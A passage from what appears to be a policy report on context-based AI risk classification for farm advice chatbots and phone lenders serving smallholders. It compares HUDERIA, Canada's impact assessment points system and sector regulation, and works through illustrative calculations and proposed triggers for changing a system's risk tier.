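Clause 14 of Kenya's bill offered one sensible answer to the shortage of staff by letting the Commissioner delegate powers to existing regulators. The central bank could have handled loan apps, and the Pest Control Products Board, which registers Kenya's pesticides, could have checked what chatbots recommend. Latif objects that the bill set up no procedure for resolving conflicts between these bodies and gave the central bank no seat on its advisory committee. The pesticide board had no seat on the committee either.

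## Proposals for classifying risk by context

Kenya's bill would have put weather forecasts sent by text and a pest chatbot in the same tier because both serve agriculture, and the EU's list leaves both out. Four other approaches give more weight to the circumstances in which a system is used. The Council of Europe's method covers most of what matters to a smallholder but is voluntary, and Canada's points system binds only the federal government. A simple calculation for a one-acre farm indicates what a regulator would have to measure to go further, and even one with few staff could measure some of it.

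### Scenarios instead of fields of use

Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and three colleagues proposed in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023) and *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) that the EU should apply its risk categories to concrete scenarios rather than to whole fields of use. They borrowed their framework from the UN's climate science panel, which explains the risk from a flood or drought in terms of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. An assessor describes a scenario, identifies what drives each of these four factors and considers how they interact.

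For a pest chatbot in a Kenyan village, the hazard would be a wrong spray recommendation, and a missing local manual might be one of its drivers. Exposure would cover the fields of everyone who might follow the advice, and vulnerability would include those farmers' lack of savings. The response is what people do about the risk, such as setting up a helpline. A response can add a risk of its own, for instance if no one answers the calls and a farmer loses a day. The assessor also considers other risks present at the same time, so a wrong dose would be rated as more serious in a drought year.

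Assessors then apply a proportionality test like the one courts use when rights conflict. They ask whether a restriction would reduce the risk, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the gain outweighs the loss, such as the advice farmers would miss if the chatbot closed. The result would help decide the system's risk category and therefore its duties. Regulators could use the method to apply the AI Act, and firms could use it to manage their own risks.

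The method's main weakness is that its result depends on the scenario chosen. A developer could honestly describe an educated farmer who lives next to a pesticide shop, while a regulator described a widow who cannot read the label. Novelli and colleagues illustrated the method with large language models. Later research cites it, including *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), but no regulator seems to classify systems this way.

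### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has published a fuller procedure called HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides it into four parts:

1. *Context analysis.* The team describes the system, its setting and the people it may affect, lists risk factors and makes a first estimate of the possible harms.
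2. *Consultation.* The team seeks the views of people the system may affect, especially those most at risk.
3. *Risk and impact assessment.* The team studies the harms in more detail.
4. *Mitigation plan.* The team decides how to reduce the harms and, where appropriate, how people can get a remedy.

The team estimates each harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. If the team finds only minor or unlikely harms in the context analysis, it can stop there, so a weather text service might never reach the consultation stage. The team also asks whether the system is needed and what risk it adds compared with how people already do the job.

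Several of the method's questions apply well to smallholders. How reversible a harm is depends partly on who suffers it, because some groups need much more effort to recover. Exposure means the share of a group that is harmed, so harm to 300 of a village's 400 farmers would count as high exposure even if the service had a million users. Assessors also consider whether a system does wider harm in combination with others that serve similar purposes, so a lender would have to consider a customer's other phone loans.

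The Council of Europe lets the authority or project team decide how to combine the four variables, so two teams could study the same chatbot and reach different conclusions. The method is not binding and assigns no legal tier. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* mentions pilots but gives no results. In April 2026 the detailed materials for consulting affected people did not yet exist, although consultation is when a lender or developer would be most likely to hear from farmers.

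### Canada's points

Canada has the most practical experience. Federal departments must fill in a questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last modified in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). They also cover a decision's effect on people's economic interests and whether some groups will suffer most.

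A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Who may decide | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | none | software alone | none |
| II | 26% to 50% | at least one expert | software alone | none |
| III | 51% to 75% | at least one expert | a person | head of the department |
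| IV | above 75% | at least two experts | a person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The requirements in the table come from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

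Adding up points can understate serious harm. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points in total. A system that scored the maximum on all of them and zero on everything else would reach 36% and fall in Level II, where software may decide without a person. Real systems with severe effects would usually pick up points elsewhere, notably on the questions about data, which are worth 55. But a pest chatbot that needs little personal data could ruin a family and still score low. To prevent this, points for serious harm would have to override the total.

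The department that runs the system also scores it. If officials do not know the answer to a question, they must choose the option with the fewest points, which lowers the score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps to prioritise employment insurance claims gives it 30 points, which places it in Level I. Outside experts did not have to review the model, because that requirement starts at Level II. A system wrongly scored at Level I therefore skips the review most likely to catch the error.

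In *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, counted 22 published assessments and found their quality uneven. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Canada's separate register of government AI, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems, though many of them make no decisions about the public. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that the register describes the technology but mostly leaves out how staff use their own judgment, what training they need and how uncertain the results are. The paper warns that publishing such records can become a compliance exercise that gives people no way to challenge a decision.

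The directive does not apply to private lenders or to chatbots run by charities. A version that covered them would need a different check on self-scoring, because a company has more to gain from a low score than a department does.

### Leaving it to sector regulators

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) proposes taking credit scoring off the EU's high-risk list and relying on financial rules instead. Lawmakers would update those rules where the AI Act goes further, mainly on human oversight, and financial supervisors would enforce them. For products such as medical devices and machinery, the AI Act would apply directly again to any sector whose rules had not caught up by August 2028. The paper does not spell out the same fallback for credit scoring, where it would be just as useful.

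The proposal is based partly on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The German online bank N26 reported that the Act's required assessment overlapped by about 90% with bank rules it already followed, but the sample was too small to show how common such overlap is. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study. In July 2026 the EU adopted part of the idea by moving machinery out of the Act's direct reach, but credit scoring is still on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

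The approach works only where a capable sector regulator exists. N26 has one, but many phone lenders are not banks. Kenya's central bank regulates these lenders' prices and debt collection but not how their software makes decisions. A sector regulator could still write rules that no general AI law would contain, such as tying the repayment date of a seed loan to the harvest. Farm advice has almost no regulator, so taking it off a general list would leave it with hardly any rules.

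These four approaches come from Europe and Canada. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 combined a list of high-risk uses with criteria for adding others, including how vulnerable the affected people are and how hard the harm is to undo. Vietnam's law requires providers to consider who their users are (see the previous section). The developers of the Bengali chatbot KrishokTech went further and sorted individual questions, sending those about toxic pesticides to a helpline but not those about plant spacing.

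### One acre or five hundred

Suppose a farm chatbot is 99.5% accurate for every user, and each wrong answer, if followed, destroys the crop on one acre. A farmer with 500 acres who follows one wrong answer loses 0.2% of her crop, while a household with a single acre loses its whole crop. Hacker and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where software that declares every patient healthy can be 99% accurate if only 1% are ill.

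Average losses don't show the difference either. If an acre's crop is worth 40,000 shillings (about $310), each answer costs either farmer 200 shillings on average. If the large farmer asked a separate question about each acre, she would lose two or three acres in a typical season, or 0.5% of her crop, and could budget for that. The household also loses 0.5% of its crop on average, but it loses nothing in most seasons and the whole crop in a bad one. Over 20 seasons, its chance of losing a whole crop at least once is about 10% if it follows one answer a season and 63% if it follows ten.

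A large farm protects a farmer only if they spread their risks. Mr Wu in Anhui had ten hectares of sesame and lost nearly all of it because he sprayed the whole field relying on a single plan.

Suppose that 1,000 households farming one acre each ask a chatbot about the same pest in the same week, and that each has a one in 200 chance of losing its crop because the answer is wrong. If the errors are independent, about five households lose their crops. If each of those households needs 600 kilograms of maize for the year, the other 995 could replace all of it by giving about three kilograms each. But if the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, there is a one in 200 chance that all 1,000 households lose their crops. The average number of households that lose their crops is still five, but when all the crops fail, no neighbour has any maize to give.

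Debt makes a crop failure worse. A household might owe 6,000 shillings to each of four lenders. Each lender sees only its own loan, which looks safe at 15% of a 40,000-shilling harvest, but the household owes 60% of the harvest before fees. If the crop fails, it still owes the 24,000 shillings and has no harvest to sell.

### Six things to measure

The example suggests six variables, some of which resemble the Council of Europe's questions and the criteria in Article 7(2) of the EU's AI Act. The list is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

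| Variable | What it means here | Where the figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss relative to income | The largest plausible loss as a share of a year's income, including food the household grows | Household surveys |
| Ability to check | Whether the user can find out that an answer is wrong before acting on it | Phone surveys, distance to an adviser or pesticide shop |
| Reversibility | How long recovery takes | Months to the next sowing, length of a blacklisting |
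| Correlation between users | How many people act on the same output or suffer the same shock | Chatbot logs, loans by district |
| Total debt | What a borrower owes all lenders, compared with income month by month | Credit bureaus |
| Access to redress | Whether anyone pays for the loss, and how soon | Complaint and compensation records |

The first two variables affect the expected harm of an answer. If the one-acre farmer follows four in five bad answers, she loses an average of 0.4% of her crop per answer. If the 500-acre farmer follows one in five, she loses 0.0002%, a share 2,000 times smaller. Correlation between users changes the size of a disaster but not the average loss, so the regulator would also have to estimate the losses in a bad season.

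A regulator would apply the variables to a service's users as a group, not to each household. It might survey a few hundred users by phone, as 60 Decibels did for Farmer.Chat. A developer could use the same survey to learn about its users if it did not already know them.

On these measures, a weather text would usually rank low, because a farmer can also look at the sky and ask her neighbours. It would rank higher if thousands of households sowed on the date it gave. A first loan of $5 would also rank low, but a $100 loan to someone who already had four other loans would not. Pesticide advice would rank high on almost every measure except total debt.

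### Moving a system between tiers

Some of these figures change after launch. A lender may start with office workers and expand to farmers, or a chatbot may get worse when its developer switches models. A regulator could therefore set an initial tier and change it when measurements cross a published threshold. The thresholds below are invented examples.

| Signal | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
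| Dangerous errors in 500 test questions about pesticides | 6 or more | Strict tier, and no doses in answers until the chatbot passes a new test |
| Same pesticide recommendation in one district in one week | 100 farmers | An agronomist checks it before more farmers receive it |
| Borrowers who paid late fees on three loans in a row | 10% of customers | Strict tier, with limits on larger loans |
| Default rate compared with other lenders in the same county | Twice as high | Audit of the scoring model |
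| Complaints that the regulator upheld | 5 per 10,000 users | Inspection |

Small samples mislead. In a test of 500 questions, a chatbot that makes a dangerous error in 0.5% of its answers would make six or more only about 4% of the time, while one with a 2% error rate would do so about 93% of the time. In a test of 50 questions, the chatbot with the 2% error rate would make no dangerous errors more than a third of the time.

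Regulators need to compare a lender's default rate with those of other local lenders. Suppose a lender's default rate in one county doubles from 13% to 26% during a drought. If the other lenders' rates there have doubled too, the drought probably explains the increase, and a stricter tier would punish the lender for serving farmers. It would make more sense to stop all lenders in the county from charging late fees and blacklisting borrowers for a time. A low default rate should not earn a lender a lower tier, since borrowers may be eating less to make their payments.

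A cluster of upheld complaints is good evidence that something is wrong, but a lack of complaints may mean only that borrowers are ashamed or do not know where to complain. A sensible rule might therefore raise a system's risk rating after one strong sign of harm, and lower it only after two harvests without such signs and an independent test.

Most of these signals appear after someone has lost a crop or fallen into debt, but the count of identical recommendations can appear earlier. When a chatbot sends the same answer to hundreds of farmers, one agronomist can protect them all by checking that answer before they spray.

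### Objections from firms and regulators

The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed raised conflicting concerns. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment software firm Empion argued that an AI system's effects depend on its context and are hard to determine in advance, which is a criticism of fixed categories. Sejal Tolksdorf, an adviser on regulation, said that a product's risk category affects its development time, budget and sales, so a firm needs to know it early. This planning is harder if the category can change.

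Published thresholds and one season's notice would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because a lender cannot predict who its customers will be in three years. Some interviewees wanted extra tiers between limited and high risk. Michael Kolain, of the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, objected that this meant "adding more complexity and legal uncertainty". His objection would apply more strongly to scoring every system on six variables, and less strongly to a few triggers that most firms would never reach.

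Regulators with few staff could not score every system either, but testing is more manageable. If an agronomist takes five minutes to check an answer, checking 500 answers from one chatbot takes about 42 hours. Doing this twice a year for 20 chatbots would take roughly 1,700 hours, or about one full-time post. Kenya's bill might have needed nine posts just to read compliance reports. For lenders, software could calculate most of the signals from loan records, although someone would still have to check that the records were complete. Measuring total debt would be harder, because every lender would have to report promptly to the credit bureaus.

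Small developers would bear little cost if the regulator ran the tests with a shared set of questions, but full impact assessments could be expensive. Consulting farmers in ten villages, for example, might cost a charity more than building its chatbot. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, ask what resources such assessments need, who pays and how organisations respond to the evidence. The Council of Europe's early screening would spare low-risk services the expense of a full assessment, but the charity would still have to pay an expert to do the screening.

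Canada's questionnaire shows how easily a self-assessment can understate risk. Signals from credit bureaus, helplines and independent tests are harder to manipulate because the firm does not produce them, but firms would still try. A lender could keep its default rate down by rolling unpaid loans into new ones, which is why the table also includes repeated late fees. A chatbot company could train its model on the test questions, so the regulator would have to replace them regularly.

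The most serious objection to classifying services by their users is that stricter duties for services with poor users give firms a reason to turn those users away, which could cut off the households the duties were meant to protect. Suppose the strict tier costs a lender 5 million shillings a year and applies when more than half of its customers are smallholders. A lender at 52% could escape it by turning away a few thousand farmers. Basing the stricter duties on a firm's conduct or error rate largely avoids this problem, since refusing farmers would not make a chatbot's pesticide doses more accurate. But a lender judged on its default rate could still lower it by refusing the farmers with the least land.

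### A short list with triggers, or conduct rules alone

One compromise would combine a short list of high-risk uses with a few triggers for regulatory action. The list might contain credit scoring, including scoring from farm data, and software that recommends a pesticide or its dose. All other systems would start without heavy obligations, but the regulator could test or restrict one when a signal crossed its threshold.

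EU law already has a similar provision. Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities order corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues want courts to read this power narrowly, because firms that have followed the rules need to know when an authority can still intervene. Publishing thresholds for intervention would partly address that concern.

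The alternative is to drop risk tiers and rely on conduct rules, as Kenya, India and Nigeria already largely do for loan apps. For farm advice, a rule could forbid recommending a pesticide for any crop its official label does not cover. It would apply equally to a chatbot, a shopkeeper and a visiting officer, so nobody would have to decide what counts as AI or who the typical user is. In lending, a rule could require seed loans to fall due after the harvest unless the farmer chose otherwise, which would help a one-acre farmer more than any classification of the lender's software.

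Conduct rules work only for harms that someone has foreseen, and only if a regulator notices when a firm breaks them. These rules probably suit lending better than farm advice, because the harms of lending are well known and lenders keep records of every loan. Farm chatbots are newer and less well understood, so the case for testing them and acting on the results is stronger. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using triggers to find problems and conduct rules to fix them for every firm.

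None of these proposals would compensate the first household to lose its crop. If the operator in the one-acre example had to compensate farmers, each answer they followed would cost it 200 shillings on average, or about $1.50. That is more than a year of AI-assisted advice costs per farmer, so the operator could not afford to keep giving such answers. If it cut the error rate to one in 20,000, the cost would fall to 2 shillings per answer. Compensation would rise and fall with the harm, without tiers. But a farmer would have to prove that the advice, not the rain or a pest, had killed her crop. A charity that feared one large claim might also stop answering questions about pesticides.
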